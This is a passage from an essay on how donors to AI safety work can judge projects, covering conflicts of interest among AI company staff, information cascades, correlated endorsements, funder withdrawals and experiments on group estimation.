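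Defenders reply that employees disagree with one another, that some criticise their company's policies, and that some may fund its opponents. They add that governments and foundations with no stake in the companies also pay for safety work, and that staff who refused their shares would avoid the conflict but lose money that could do a lot of good. Some also say they have argued for costly safety measures at work without thinking about the share price. This reply is weak because people often don't notice what influences them.

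Another reply to the critics is that friends and colleagues distort a person's judgement more than owning shares does. That may well be true, but it strengthens the critics' case, because an employee who sells her shares still has the same friends. The same point applies to people who think the companies should stop, most of whom have friends who agree with them.

Nobody can yet say how large the effect will be, because most of the money hasn't moved. One way to find out is to compare how fast donations grow over the next five years for groups that call for binding limits on AI companies and for groups whose work the companies can use. A gap wouldn't prove bias, because one kind of group might do better work. It would be stronger evidence of bias if donors with no shares in the companies didn't show the same pattern.

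An employee of an AI company can reduce her conflict of interest by selling shares. One reader of *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* decided to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares to give the money away quickly. Many Anthropic staff can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027. If an employee is reluctant to fund a group that criticises her employer, she can also ask herself whether she would fund it if it used the same methods to criticise only a rival company. If she would, she should be suspicious of her reluctance. She could then leave that decision to someone who owns no AI shares and doesn't work at an AI company, and keep deciding for herself on projects that don't affect her employer.

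## What is lost when most donors defer?

Deferring can be reasonable for each donor and still be bad for donors as a group. An employee of an AI company may well get a better decision by leaving it to an outsider who owns no shares in the company. But if thousands of employees defer to the same three outsiders, the field gets three judgements instead of possibly thousands.

A donor who defers to an adviser usually loses little herself. She inherits her adviser's mistakes and can't tell which news should change her mind, but she avoids many mistakes of her own. Most of the loss falls on other people. If she knows something about the project that her adviser doesn't, nobody else hears it. Her gift also looks to the next donor like a second opinion in the project's favour, although it reflects only her adviser's opinion.

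### A line of donors

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how sensible people can copy one another into a mistake. In its model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something, and each sees what earlier people chose but not why.

Suppose donors are deciding whether to fund a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each donor has private evidence that points the right way 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others' evidence. A donor who finds the two choices equally attractive flips a coin.

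The first donor has only her own evidence, so she follows it. Suppose it is favourable and she gives. The second donor can infer from her gift that her evidence was favourable. If his is too, he gives. If his is unfavourable, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he flips a coin.

Suppose the second donor also gives, and the third donor's evidence is unfavourable. She knows that the first donor saw favourable evidence, and that the second either did too or flipped a coin. Two gifts in a row happen 59.5 per cent of the time when the project is good and 19.5 per cent of the time when it is bad, so the odds are about 3 to 1 that it is good. Her own evidence lowers them to about 1.3 to 1, a 57 per cent chance, so she should still give. Since she would have given whatever her evidence was, the fourth donor learns nothing from her gift, and he and every later donor are in the same position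 as she was.

Two refusals at the start lead to a run of refusals in the same way. If the first two donors choose differently, the third follows her own evidence, as if she were the first. With evidence that is right with probability p, the chance that a long line settles on the wrong choice is

(1 − p)(2 − p) ÷ 2(1 − p + p²).

For p = 0.7, about 25 per cent of lines go wrong (0.39 ÷ 1.58). Lines also settle quickly, with 96 per cent settled by the fourth donor. Even if the evidence is right 90 per cent of the time, about 6 per cent of lines go wrong.

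A donor far down the line is therefore right about 75 per cent of the time. Copying helps her, because on her own she would be right 70 per cent of the time. But if 25 donors shared their evidence and went with the majority of it, they would be right 98 per cent of the time. The field loses about 23 percentage points of accuracy, even though no donor in the line acted foolishly.

Copying can do more harm when the first donor is an expert. If her evidence is even slightly better than everyone else's, the second donor copies her, and so does everyone after him, so every decision rests on her evidence alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from the third person on would be better off if the first were slightly worse informed than the rest, because the second would then use his own evidence. They suggest that the best-informed people should ideally decide last, but doubt that this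 order would arise by itself. A large funder could get part of the benefit by keeping its decision private until smaller donors have written down theirs.

### Do real people behave like this?

In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model on students. They used two urns containing balls of the same two colours, with a different colour making up two-thirds of the balls in each. The experimenters picked an urn without revealing which. Six students took turns privately seeing one ball drawn from it and then publicly guessing which urn it was, and those who guessed right earned money. A cascade formed in roughly seven out of ten rounds where the early guesses made one possible, and some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn.

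The students knew exactly how reliable everyone's evidence was, which donors never do. They also had no reason to worry about looking foolish. *Information Cascades* (Hung and Plott, 2001) repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with one another, and substantial cascades formed in that version too. It may be closer to grantmaking, where backing a failure alone probably hurts a grantmaker's reputation more than backing one along with everyone else.

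Gifts also differ from guesses about urns in that donors choose how much to give. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Lee that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, they generally converge on the right one. A donor who usually gives $50,000 reveals some doubt when she gives $5,000, but only to people who know what she usually gives.

Gifts to a bad project also stop eventually, because the project runs out of uses for money, but refusals can continue indefinitely. The 1992 paper gives the example of a manuscript rejected by one journal. A referee at a second journal who hears about the rejection leans towards rejecting it too, and a third referee leans further. A team with three refusals from funders may be in the same position, and if it breaks up, nobody will learn whether the funders were wrong.

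The main reply is that cascades break easily. A whole line of donors depends on its first few choices, so one piece of public evidence, even slightly weaker than a single donor's private evidence, can be enough to make the next donor use her own. In one calculation by Bikhchandani and colleagues, where each person's private evidence is right 75 per cent of the time, 81 per cent of lines have settled on the right choice by the thousandth person. Adding an average of one piece of public evidence per thousand people raises this to 86 per cent, and an average of ten raises it to 98 per cent.

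A few evaluators who publish their reasons could restore much of what is lost when most donors defer. A donor who defers can also help by telling others her independent impression and what it is based on.

Evaluators don't publish everything they think, though. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times. Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, describes many organisations he likes but leaves out, without naming them, those he considers a poor use of extra money and those his full opinion would probably hurt. He also leaves out groups that asked him to and groups he didn't have time to assess, so readers can't tell what he thinks of a group from its absence. This is considerate, but it means that donors hear evaluators' praise and few of their doubts. A run of mistaken gifts may therefore last longer than the calculation suggests.

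### Ten endorsements

The team with the agent tests sends the donor a list of ten people who endorse its work. If the errors of n equally good judges have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ten endorsers and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. Three endorsers with a correlation of 0.1 would be worth 2.5 independent ones, so the donor would do better with three people who barely know one another than with the team's list of ten.

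Suppose each endorser's estimate of the chance of success is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If the donor assumes that all ten are independent, she will think their average is typically wrong by about 3 points, when it is actually wrong by over 7.

She can't measure ρ, but she can find out where each opinion came from by asking the endorsers what they saw for themselves, when they made up their minds, and whose opinion they had already heard. Shared mistakes are especially useful clues. If four people tell her that five companies have tried the tests, and the true number is two, they probably read the same document or talked to the same person.

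Suppose five of the ten read one grantmaker's write-up, three watched the team's demonstration at a workshop, one used to employ the lead engineer, and one ran the tests on her own company's agent. That gives the donor at most four independent sources, and maybe fewer, because the grantmaker could have relied on the former employer. The donor should spend her time on the former employer and the woman who ran the tests, since the team had less control over what they saw.

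Donors should treat a list of funders the same way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match gifts to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, and matched a $100,000 gift from Ngo. The offer reflected the fund's own judgement of Lightcone, but the amount it paid also depended on what other donors gave, so a larger match is not evidence of stronger approval from the fund.

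### When a funder leaves

Deference also makes projects depend on fewer people. Suppose a group's only funder has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year. The group then has a 10 per cent chance of losing its whole budget. If five funders each pay a fifth, and each has the same chance of leaving independently, the expected loss is unchanged, but the group has less than a 1 per cent chance of losing three-fifths or more of its budget. If all five follow one adviser, they may leave together, and the risk of losing everything is 10 per cent again. (These figures are invented.)

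The FTX Future Fund paid for AI safety and other work on the long-term future with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the people running the fund resigned together, saying they expected it to be unable to honour many of its grants. Fortune (2022) reported that the status of all its grants was unclear. Even an excellent project could lose its money, and a perfect understanding of every grantee would not have warned a donor of the collapse. Additional funders would have protected the grantees better than funders with better judgment.

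Fortune also reported a $15 million grant to Longview, an organisation that advises donors. Longview's advisers included Nick Beckstead, the Future Fund's chief executive, and Will MacAskill, an adviser to the fund. Such overlaps are common in a small field and don't show that the grant was bad. But a donor who heard the same recommendation from Longview and the fund could easily have counted it as two independent opinions.

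In the other case, the funder still had plenty of money. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced in 2024 that it would leave several areas, which together made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants. It said that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin. Good Ventures made the decision, not the staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and it was "not reflective of the value of" the work done by the groups that lost funding. A donor who took the withdrawal as a sign that those groups' work was poor would have been deferring to a judgement that nobody had made.

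A small change for Good Ventures had a large effect on some recipients. Its grants for farmed invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of Rethink Priorities' recent work. Another funder agreed to sustain the insect research through 2026, but other projects lacked secure funding. The change also affected some AI safety work. One recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that groups in the areas Good Ventures wouldn't support had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and had to meet a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in that fund's 2024 round.

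Since then, Good Ventures has become willing to consider some of what it had ruled out, including research on whether digital minds matter morally and more AI policy work on the political right. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in March 2026 that it had directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and that over $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as the year before. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, Tuna said she had always hoped the organisation would serve a wider set of donors.

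Having more donors makes the field less vulnerable to any one of them losing their money or interest. But if the new donors all rely on Coefficient Giving's research, its mistakes will affect their grants too. They may not rely on it that heavily, since its staff said in late 2024 that the other funders they advised on catastrophic risks turned down most of their recommendations. Whether the Anthropic money makes the field more varied will depend on how many of its owners also turn down recommendations.

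### One bet in Washington

Leicht worries that much of the coming political money will reach only a few like-minded organisations. His example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in 2026. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry had long wanted.

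Leicht thinks someone who cares about AI safety could reasonably have supported or opposed that bargain. The prominent AI safety groups all rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. In his account, they were betting that public concern about AI would get them a better deal later. They had also joined a broad alliance to defend state laws, and most of its members would never trade those laws away. He considers the bet legitimate, but complains that a politician with a different idea for making AI safe finds no organisation ready to support it and may decide not to raise it.

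He expects donors to make this worse without meaning to. The established groups have experienced staff and connections, so they attract new money, and the record they build with it brings in more. Their record is real evidence of competence, unlike the fortieth gift in a cascade. But donors can't use it to judge whether a strategy nobody funded would have worked better.

Leicht admits that he liked the bill and that it would probably have failed anyway. His example shows that one position lacked an advocate, but not that the position was right. Competing safety groups might also weaken one another if legislators can always point to the group that asks for the least. A donor who shares the established groups' strategy can reasonably keep funding them. A donor who only assumes that these groups speak for everyone concerned about AI should first read what they said about this bill.

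### What a nearby donor can see

Zvi argues that the best places to give are where the donor has local knowledge. For example, she may know from three years of working with someone that he finishes what he starts, even though he writes terrible applications. Large funders prefer projects that are legible, meaning that a stranger can check them from documents, credentials or past results. Zvi says that the less legible a project is, the more excited a donor should be about it, as long as she can judge it herself.

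His main reason is adverse selection, in which better-informed people take the good options and leave the rest. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 legible projects, half of them good. A fund examines 50 and pays for 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. A donor then chooses among the remaining 75, of which 40 per cent are good. Only 20 per cent of the projects the fund declined are good, compared with 50 per cent of those it never examined. Knowing why a project still needs money can therefore be more useful than spending another afternoon studying its budget.

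If a second, equally accurate fund assesses the declined projects independently, only about 6 per cent of those it also declines are good. If it copies the first fund's decisions, the figure is still 20 per cent. So a donor needs to know whether two refusals were made independently, just as she does with endorsements.

Refusals are hard to interpret even when they are independent. Open Philanthropy's staff have said they often decline work they think is good, either because they are the wrong funder for it or because they have other priorities that quarter. They have also said that most guesses they hear about their reasons are wrong. Zvi says he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and had to rely on rules of thumb, so he may have passed over a project only because he was short of time.

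Large funders also can't easily support some work, however good it is. An organisation that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars can easily miss a new group that needs $100,000, or one that needs it within days. Policy groups outside the United States may be better off with local donors. Some groups don't want money from a funder with past or present connections to AI companies. Even when a large funder has the money for a grant, making it may use up political capital or its leaders' attention.

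A funding gap may exist because nobody has found good projects to fund. Critics said that Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some policy work on the political right had left groups doing that work short of money. Open Philanthropy's staff answered that they had searched for years, that other donors had millions available, and that few projects were good enough. The critics thought that the staff never met most of the people who could do this work, and that the main funder's reputation had put founders off. A donor who knows a capable conservative policy expert can get some evidence by asking whether the expert ever considered starting a group and, if so, why they didn't.

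Local knowledge can also mislead a donor. People like their friends' projects, and once a donor is known to have money and make her own decisions, her friends have a reason to tell her what she wants to hear. According to Zvi, Jaan Tallinn created the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely so that he could truthfully say he didn't decide where his donations went, and not have to wonder whether everyone he talked to was fundraising. A donor who judges for herself may gradually make the conversations she learns from less candid.

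### Ngo's bets

Ngo had sold some OpenAI shares for the first time and was giving more than ten times as much as in any earlier year. He listed about $460,000 in donations for 2025, including $100,000 that Manifund had given him to grant. He had started out seeing himself as giving on behalf of the AI safety community, but by the time he published the list, he wanted to fund things he was unusually excited about.

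He gave two reasons. He controls only a tiny share of the community's money, so others will fund the widely accepted projects with or without him. He has also spent years developing views that few others share, and thinks betting on his own taste in research offers the best chance of an outsized return.

He counted three of his grants as bets on that taste: $50,000 to the Alignment of Complex Systems group, $50,000 to Janus, who experiments with the characters that AI models adopt, and $100,000 to Sahil, a researcher with an ambitious and unusual vision of AI's future. He made two others because he thought the community as a whole should fund such things. One was $100,000 to Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, and he would now give it perhaps half as much. The other was about $25,000 for a public debate in London on whether AI could rapidly improve itself. He would no longer fund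 the debate, partly because he had lost faith in public outreach. He placed his gifts to Lightcone and to a series of conferences somewhere between these two kinds of grant, and had become more sceptical of conferences in general.

These second thoughts are about what kind of donor Ngo should be. He was writing in the same year as the grants, too early to know whether the three bets would do better than the other gifts, and he said he was still confused about how likely Sahil's plans were to work. He has long experience of talking to these researchers and finding that it improves his own thinking, which is the kind of local knowledge Zvi recommends. That experience supports Ngo's judgement of the people better than his judgement of what their research will achieve.

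Ngo's next step was to hire research assistants for himself, which he expected to use up most of the following year's donation budget if it went well. He is the person best placed to carry out his own ideas, and he liked not being answerable to an outside funder, but this also means no funder can tell him that an idea is bad. A donor without his years in research can copy his reasoning about small shares of a large pool but not his taste, so she should look for whatever she knows unusually well herself.

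### What variety costs

When donors judge for themselves, they also fund more bad projects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an adviser's picks succeed 40 per cent of the time and donors' own picks 25 per cent. Ten donors who each fund one project will average four successes if they follow the adviser and two and a half if they don't.

But some of those projects would have been funded anyway. If that is true of half the adviser's picks and a tenth of the donors' own, following the adviser adds two successes and choosing independently adds 2.25. The results are close, and following the adviser adds more if the donors' success rate falls to 20 per cent. The comparison also leaves out the harm that a bad project might do, which matters more when any one of many donors can get it started.

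The ten donors don't all have to make the same choice. Perhaps two of them know projects the adviser has never heard of, and the other eight have only read the same public documents as he has. The eight would probably do better to follow him, but the two should back the projects they know and tell him about them.

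## How does discussion with the community improve a donor's view?

People in a small field know a lot about its projects that they never write down. A grantmaker rarely publishes his reasons for turning a team down. A researcher who spends a year on an idea that fails usually moves on without writing it up. A former colleague may know that an engineer loses interest in projects halfway through, but he won't say so publicly. A donor who talks to these people may learn such things, and may also hear an objection she would never have thought of.

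Some information goes unpublished for more ordinary reasons. When Dickens ranked 28 organisations in 2024, one reader told him that small groups often leave out details they would happily give by email, such as what they had published that year. Another said that policy groups keep some work private because opponents in Washington could exploit it, but will describe it in confidence to someone who asks.

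Donors also hear other people's conclusions in conversation, and these can mislead a donor who can't tell where they came from. Several experiments have tested when learning one another's answers makes people more accurate.

### Experiments on group estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them questions such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, answered every question five times, and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's individual answers for others, and nothing for the rest.

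Seeing other answers pulled the students' estimates together and made the students more confident, but it did not make the group's average significantly more accurate. The correct answer also ended up nearer the edge of each group's range of estimates, so the range would have been a worse guide for an outsider who consulted all twelve students. The effects were weaker for easier questions.

The researchers explain the result with an identity:

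error of the average = average individual error − variety of the estimates.

Errors are squared, and variety is the average squared distance from the group's average. Suppose a set of tests will take 20 months to build, and two advisers guess 10 and 26 (invented figures). Their squared errors are 100 and 36, which average 68. Each guess is 8 months from their average of 18, so the variety is 64. The squared error of the average is 68 − 64 = 4, which matches its being 2 months out. If the advisers then talk and both settle on 18, each is much more accurate than before, but their average is still 2 months out. A donor who hears "18" twice will probably feel surer than one who hears 10 and 26, even though her answer is no better.

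The average student did become more accurate. Becker (2018) points out in his dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, that this must be so if the estimates became less varied while the group's error stayed the same, and a later reanalysis of the data confirmed it. So a donor can improve her own estimate by hearing other people's, but she gains less from consulting several people who have already heard one another's.

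Becker also calculated that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group's average. Becker, Brackbill and Centola ran a larger experiment with 1,360 people recruited online (*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, 2017). Participants guessed quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a plate of food, then revised their guesses twice. Some were in networks of 40 where everyone had the same number of connections, and others were in networks of 40 where one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. In both types of network, people saw the average guess of those they were connected to. A control group revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's.

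In the equal networks, the average person's error fell by 23 per cent and the error of the group's average fell by 10 per cent. People who started out more accurate tended to change their answers less, so the others moved towards their answers. The networks with a central person didn't reliably improve. When that person's first guess pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the average fell by 43 per cent, but when it pulled the other way, the error rose by 19 per cent. The control group's average didn't improve.

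These people exchanged only numbers, whereas donors argue, interrupt and defer to whoever has the most experience. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát argue in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) that an ordinary discussion works like a network with a central person, because whoever talks most or argues best sways everyone else. If that person could be anyone in the group, the chance that discussion improves the group's average estimate is roughly the share of people whose first estimates lie on the same side of the average as the truth.

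Suppose five donors put the chance that a company adopts some new tests at 10, 10, 10, 15 and 55 per cent, which averages 20. Four of the five would pull the average in the right direction if the correct figure is 12, but only one would if it is 30. The donors can't tell which situation they are in without already knowing the answer. Becker and colleagues found that exchanging numbers had a fairly steady effect on accuracy, while discussion helped with some questions and hurt with others. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, likewise concluded from data on 2,885 people that the effect of influence depends on how concentrated it is and how the first estimates are spread.

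A donor may get some of the benefit of discussion without letting one person dominate. Navajas and colleagues reported in 2018 that the average of answers from small-group discussions was more accurate than the average of a large crowd. One plausible reason is that people in a small group can talk each other out of their worst guesses, while separate groups still make different mistakes. A donor can do something similar by talking to her advisers separately or in twos and threes, then combining their answers herself.

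### Why judging a project is different

Averaging works well for numerical estimates because one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. But if four advisers think a company will adopt the tests, and a fifth knows that its lawyers have banned all outside tests, an average gives that knowledge a fifth of the weight when it should settle the matter. The other four need to hear about the ban, which they can't learn by exchanging numbers.

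The best way to organise a group may therefore depend on its task. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key property of a network when a crowd makes estimates, and in Becker's experiments a central person made the outcome uncertain. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* describes a murder mystery in which the players first agree on a wrong answer, then have to abandon it when new evidence appears. Centralised networks had an advantage in this task, perhaps because someone who hears from everybody is more likely to notice a clue that doesn't fit.

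A donor who calls several advisers is at the centre of a small network, so she can combine facts that no single adviser has. But if she tells each adviser what she already thinks, their answers will drift towards hers and she'll mistake the result for independent agreement.

A donor should be particularly careful with questions that have an obvious but wrong answer. In the experiment reported in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, people saw only an anonymous summary of the group's answers, yet it influenced them substantially, even on questions of pure logic. The group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was. "Will AI companies use safety tests that they have publicly welcomed?" may be a tricky question of this kind.

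### Judging first and discussing after

The donor in the agent tests example had decided to turn the team down unless she found better evidence. Her next conversations are invented, like the rest of her story.

Before she calls anyone, she writes down her estimate for each step, how confident she is in it, and what would change her mind. Without this record, she couldn't tell later whether she had learned something from a conversation or had only become more confident, as the students in Zurich did.

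She asks the team which funders turned it down, and calls one of them without mentioning her numbers. The grantmaker tells her that tests like these never make any difference. She says, "So you think companies won't run an outsider's tests on an unreleased agent." He says that isn't what he means. His fund paid for similar tests two years ago, and two companies ran them, but the tests took three weeks and both agents were on sale before the results arrived.

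If she hadn't restated his view, she would have lowered her estimate for adoption, even though his story is a reason to raise it. He objects to the next step. Nanda's standard for understanding a position is that the person who holds it accepts your summary, and applying it here took her one sentence.

She then asks what would change his mind, and he says he would reconsider if the tests finished within a week. The team's leader tells her that a shorter set of tests could run in four days, though it would be harder to build. An engineer at one of the two companies confirms the grantmaker's story, and adds that his managers took the late results seriously and complained about not getting them sooner. The donor revises her estimates.

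| Step | Before the calls | Three-week tests | Four-day tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team builds working tests | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| A company adopts them | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The results change a release decision | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| The tests would not exist otherwise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost per changed decision | $24 million | $57 million | $17 million |

She still has to correct for how unreliable such estimates are. With her earlier reliability of 0.3, the $17 million becomes about $58 million, above her $45 million limit. If she now trusts her estimates enough to use 0.5, it becomes about $41 million, and she can fund the team on condition that it builds the four-day version. Her reason for using 0.5 is that two people who gain nothing from the grant described the same events. She shouldn't raise the reliability because they were friendly or because she now feels well informed.

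Finally, she records what changed and why. She raised her estimate of adoption because she confirmed that two companies had run similar tests. She notes the grantmaker's general pessimism on a separate line, to count only in her all-things-considered view. If an estimate has changed and she can't name the fact or argument that changed it, she has probably just drifted towards the view of the last person she spoke to.

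A donor should also look for someone who thinks the project does harm. Critics have their own interests, as when a funder who turned the project down would like to have been right, so it helps to ask them to describe events she can check.

### What readers told Dickens

Dickens published his 2024 ranking with his reasons, and the people he had judged could answer in the comments. Their replies settled some factual disputes easily. He had written that MIRI planned to address the general public, not policy-makers. Someone from MIRI replied that it addressed both, and he corrected the post. Other readers told him that the Centre for the Governance of AI does much more policy work than technical research, the reverse of what he had written. Dickens agreed that it now looked that way, but didn't pursue the question because the answer wouldn't affect his donations.

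One exchange shows how restating a donor's argument can help. A reader thought it bizarre to avoid groups because Open Philanthropy had funded them, since even a funder with poor judgement will back some good work. Dickens explained that Open Philanthropy seemed unwilling to fund policy groups that put existential risk first, or groups that work against AI companies, and he wanted groups that did both. When the reader summarised this and asked whether the summary was right, Dickens said it was nearly right but made him sound too confident. He treated the funding as weak to moderate evidence against a group, and it had stopped mattering once he looked at what each group did. The reader still disputed his premises but accepted that his position was reasonable given them.

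Then someone who had investigated a grant for Open Philanthropy mentioned that the organisation had recently recommended funding Palisade Research. Dickens's rule of thumb would therefore have excluded one of his own top five.

Another reader said the ranking was the opposite of their own beliefs, which they had formed largely by deferring. They didn't accept the ranking, but thought Dickens had found problems with groups they supported, and that these problems were probably real and, if real, important. They planned either to develop their own view further or to raise the problems with the people they deferred to. Donors who defer are often unable to judge another donor's conclusions, but they can still ask an adviser a specific question and see whether the adviser has an answer.

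The argument over whether PauseAI US does harm settled much less. The main critic came from the AI Safety and Governance Fund, which Dickens had ranked first and which competes for the same donations. The critic said PauseAI's website had once said AI-assisted hackers would probably bring down the internet and society with it. The critic argued that anyone who knew about cybersecurity would dismiss the group's other warnings after reading that. PauseAI Global had corrected the claim when the critic raised it. The critic also said PauseAI US had organised a protest against OpenAI's work with the Pentagon, when that work consisted only of open-source cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. Some protesters felt misled when they found out.

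Dickens had already read about the protest and thought it less serious than the critic did. He judged PauseAI US less competent than a hypothetical protest group that would have avoided the mistake, but more competent than most possible protest groups. Another commenter argued that if catastrophe is likely and near, it is too risky for the movement to reject imperfect advocates. The critic replied that they weren't arguing for doing nothing, and that lying to win a pause would make the world less likely to survive.

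They disagreed mainly about how much damage a misleading message does, and about whether to compare the group with an ideal one or a realistic one. Arguing more about the protest couldn't settle either point. Somebody could have asked congressional staff who had met the group whether they had heard of the protest, and whether it had changed their opinion. Dickens planned a larger gift to PauseAI US the following year.

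The critic's conflict of interest is a reason for caution, but they also volunteered unflattering facts about their own work. They told readers that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had so far given their group only a preliminary grant, and that this should lower people's opinion of the group's work. They later reported that one of the fund's evaluators feared the critic's project would overwhelm effective altruism with newcomers. A critic who discloses such things deserves more trust than one who mentions only other people's faults.

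Readers also argued about whether Dickens should have sent each group his notes before publishing. He thought that writing to 28 groups would take too long and might make him too worried about being nice. One reader who used to do this said it took only an email template, a spreadsheet and a few days' notice, but agreed that it could make a writer too worried about being nice. Another pointed out that people who read the first version of a post seldom return for the corrections. A donor who publishes nothing can avoid most of these problems by sending a team her description of its plan without her verdict.

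### A public forum for evaluations

Matt Brooks and Melissa Samworth built grantmaking.ai, a website launched in 2026 where people can discuss AI safety projects before anyone funds them. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes it as a public database of funding opportunities with information about whom and what to trust. The post argues that the field has too few grantmakers to spend its new money well, especially on small projects.

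The site's first grant round offered $1 million from Anton Makiievskyi. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, applicants publish most of their application but can keep sensitive details private, and anyone can comment. The organisers set aside $100,000 for the top commenters to grant to projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* puts individual grants at $5,000 to $50,000, so the other $900,000 could pay for 18 to 180 projects. Granted AI, which lists funding opportunities, names three reviewers and says they aimed to decide by 28 July, fifteen days after the priority deadline. Three reviewers could hardly interview everyone connected with that many projects in that time, so a comment from someone who had worked with an applicant could help them a lot.

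The grants are too recent to show whether the comments led to better choices. The experiments suggest that an early or famous commenter could sway everyone who writes afterwards. The reviewers could guard against this by scoring each application before they read the comments, then publishing which scores changed and why. That would show what the comments contributed long before anyone knows how the projects turned out. It would also give the organisers a better way to choose the top commenters than popularity, which would reward people for writing what readers already believed.

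But public comments can't replace private conversations. Few people will write under their own name that an applicant abandons projects halfway, especially if they expect to meet him at the next conference.

### When discussion misleads

If most of a group shares a mistake, discussion can reinforce it. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that people in a biased crowd move towards the most common answers, so they can end up agreeing on something far from the truth. A donor who talks only to people in AI safety runs this risk, because many of them learned the subject from the same sources. For the agent tests, she could also call someone who has managed software releases at an ordinary company and has never heard of the AI safety movement. He would know how often a late test result stops a launch.

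People also agree with one another to avoid friction. Becker describes a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed to a group's answers even when anonymous, but much less than when they could see each other. A donor who wants frank opinions from four people should therefore ask each for a written answer before they meet. Anonymity may help less if people have something to gain from agreeing. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports that people conform more when they pursue their own rewards, and that their group decides worse as a result.

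*How I failed to form views on AI safety* gives a first-hand account of the pressure. Ada, a data scientist who helped run an effective altruism group in Finland, wanted to understand why so many people in the movement worried about AI, so she read two books and took a course. In discussions, she slipped into a "me but AI safety compatible" mode, in which she used the right slang, made the right references and talked about AI safety as something "we" should work on. After course meetings she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. The discussions changed what she said in this mode but not her own intuitions, because she never voiced them.

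Her friends often answered her questions by sending a link, which seldom addressed what had confused her. If she said she had already read it, they sometimes gave up and said people could hold different views. She kept her doubts quiet for fear of insulting them, and suspected they were afraid of saying something wrong and putting her off. She couldn't understand their beliefs well enough to know whether she disagreed.

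Meanwhile, other people were deferring to her. One told her that he now took AI risk less seriously because she worked in AI and didn't seem to think it important, although she had no settled opinion. Donors can make the same mistake when they ask "What do you think?" and get a noncommittal answer, so they should also ask how much thought the other person has given the question.

Ada made more progress when she asked people what they had read before they were convinced. Most of those around her said they had always thought the subject important. Three people with a background in machine learning named *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that had made Ada take the risk less seriously. A donor can ask a grantmaker what first persuaded him to back a project, since it may not be the argument he now gives. This is one person's experience, and Ada had mostly talked to enthusiasts,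 not professional researchers. But a donor who writes down her view before a meeting can at least check afterwards whether she voiced it.

### When people want the donor's money

People are less candid with a donor once they know the donor has money to give, which is partly why Tallinn handed his decisions to others. As Anthropic's staff prepared to give away large sums in 2026, someone who had worked with major donors for years warned charities against competing for the staff's attention. Each charity gains by pitching to staff directly, but if 200 charities each approach 50 people (invented figures), the staff receive 10,000 pitches and every charity has to pay fundraisers just to keep up. Most of the staff this person had talked to preferred to find a fund they trusted.

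The same person reported that dishonest approaches to major donors are fairly common. A group may present a project meant to reduce the suffering of chickens as a way to fight climate change, because the donor cares about the climate. Or someone may ask for advice on a project when they really want money for it. After joining a foundation, one man noticed that people listened to him more closely, agreed with his ideas more and laughed more at his jokes. Nobody has counted how often any of this happens, but it would make every conversation a donor relies on less informative, since people who want her money will hesitate to tell her she is wrong.

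A team may describe its project to suit a donor's interests. She can guard against this to some extent by asking what the project is for before she says what she cares about. If the team has published an application, on grantmaking.ai for example, she can compare it with what they told her. She can also talk to people who know the subject and aren't raising money.

Zvi thinks donors, and employees of AI companies in particular, should compare notes with people they trust instead of each doing all the research. One employee could interview a team and send her notes to twenty colleagues, which would spare the team twenty more pitches. She should withhold her verdict until her colleagues have written down their own.

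## How much investigation is a donation worth?

The donor in the agent tests example was about to refuse the grant, but after speaking to three people she found she could make it on a condition. A few hours of calls made sense because $500,000 was at stake. For a $500 gift, the same calls would not have been worth her time or that of the grantmaker, team leader and engineer she spoke to.

The value of research to a donor is

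value = size of gift × chance that research changes her choice × improvement if it does − cost of the time.

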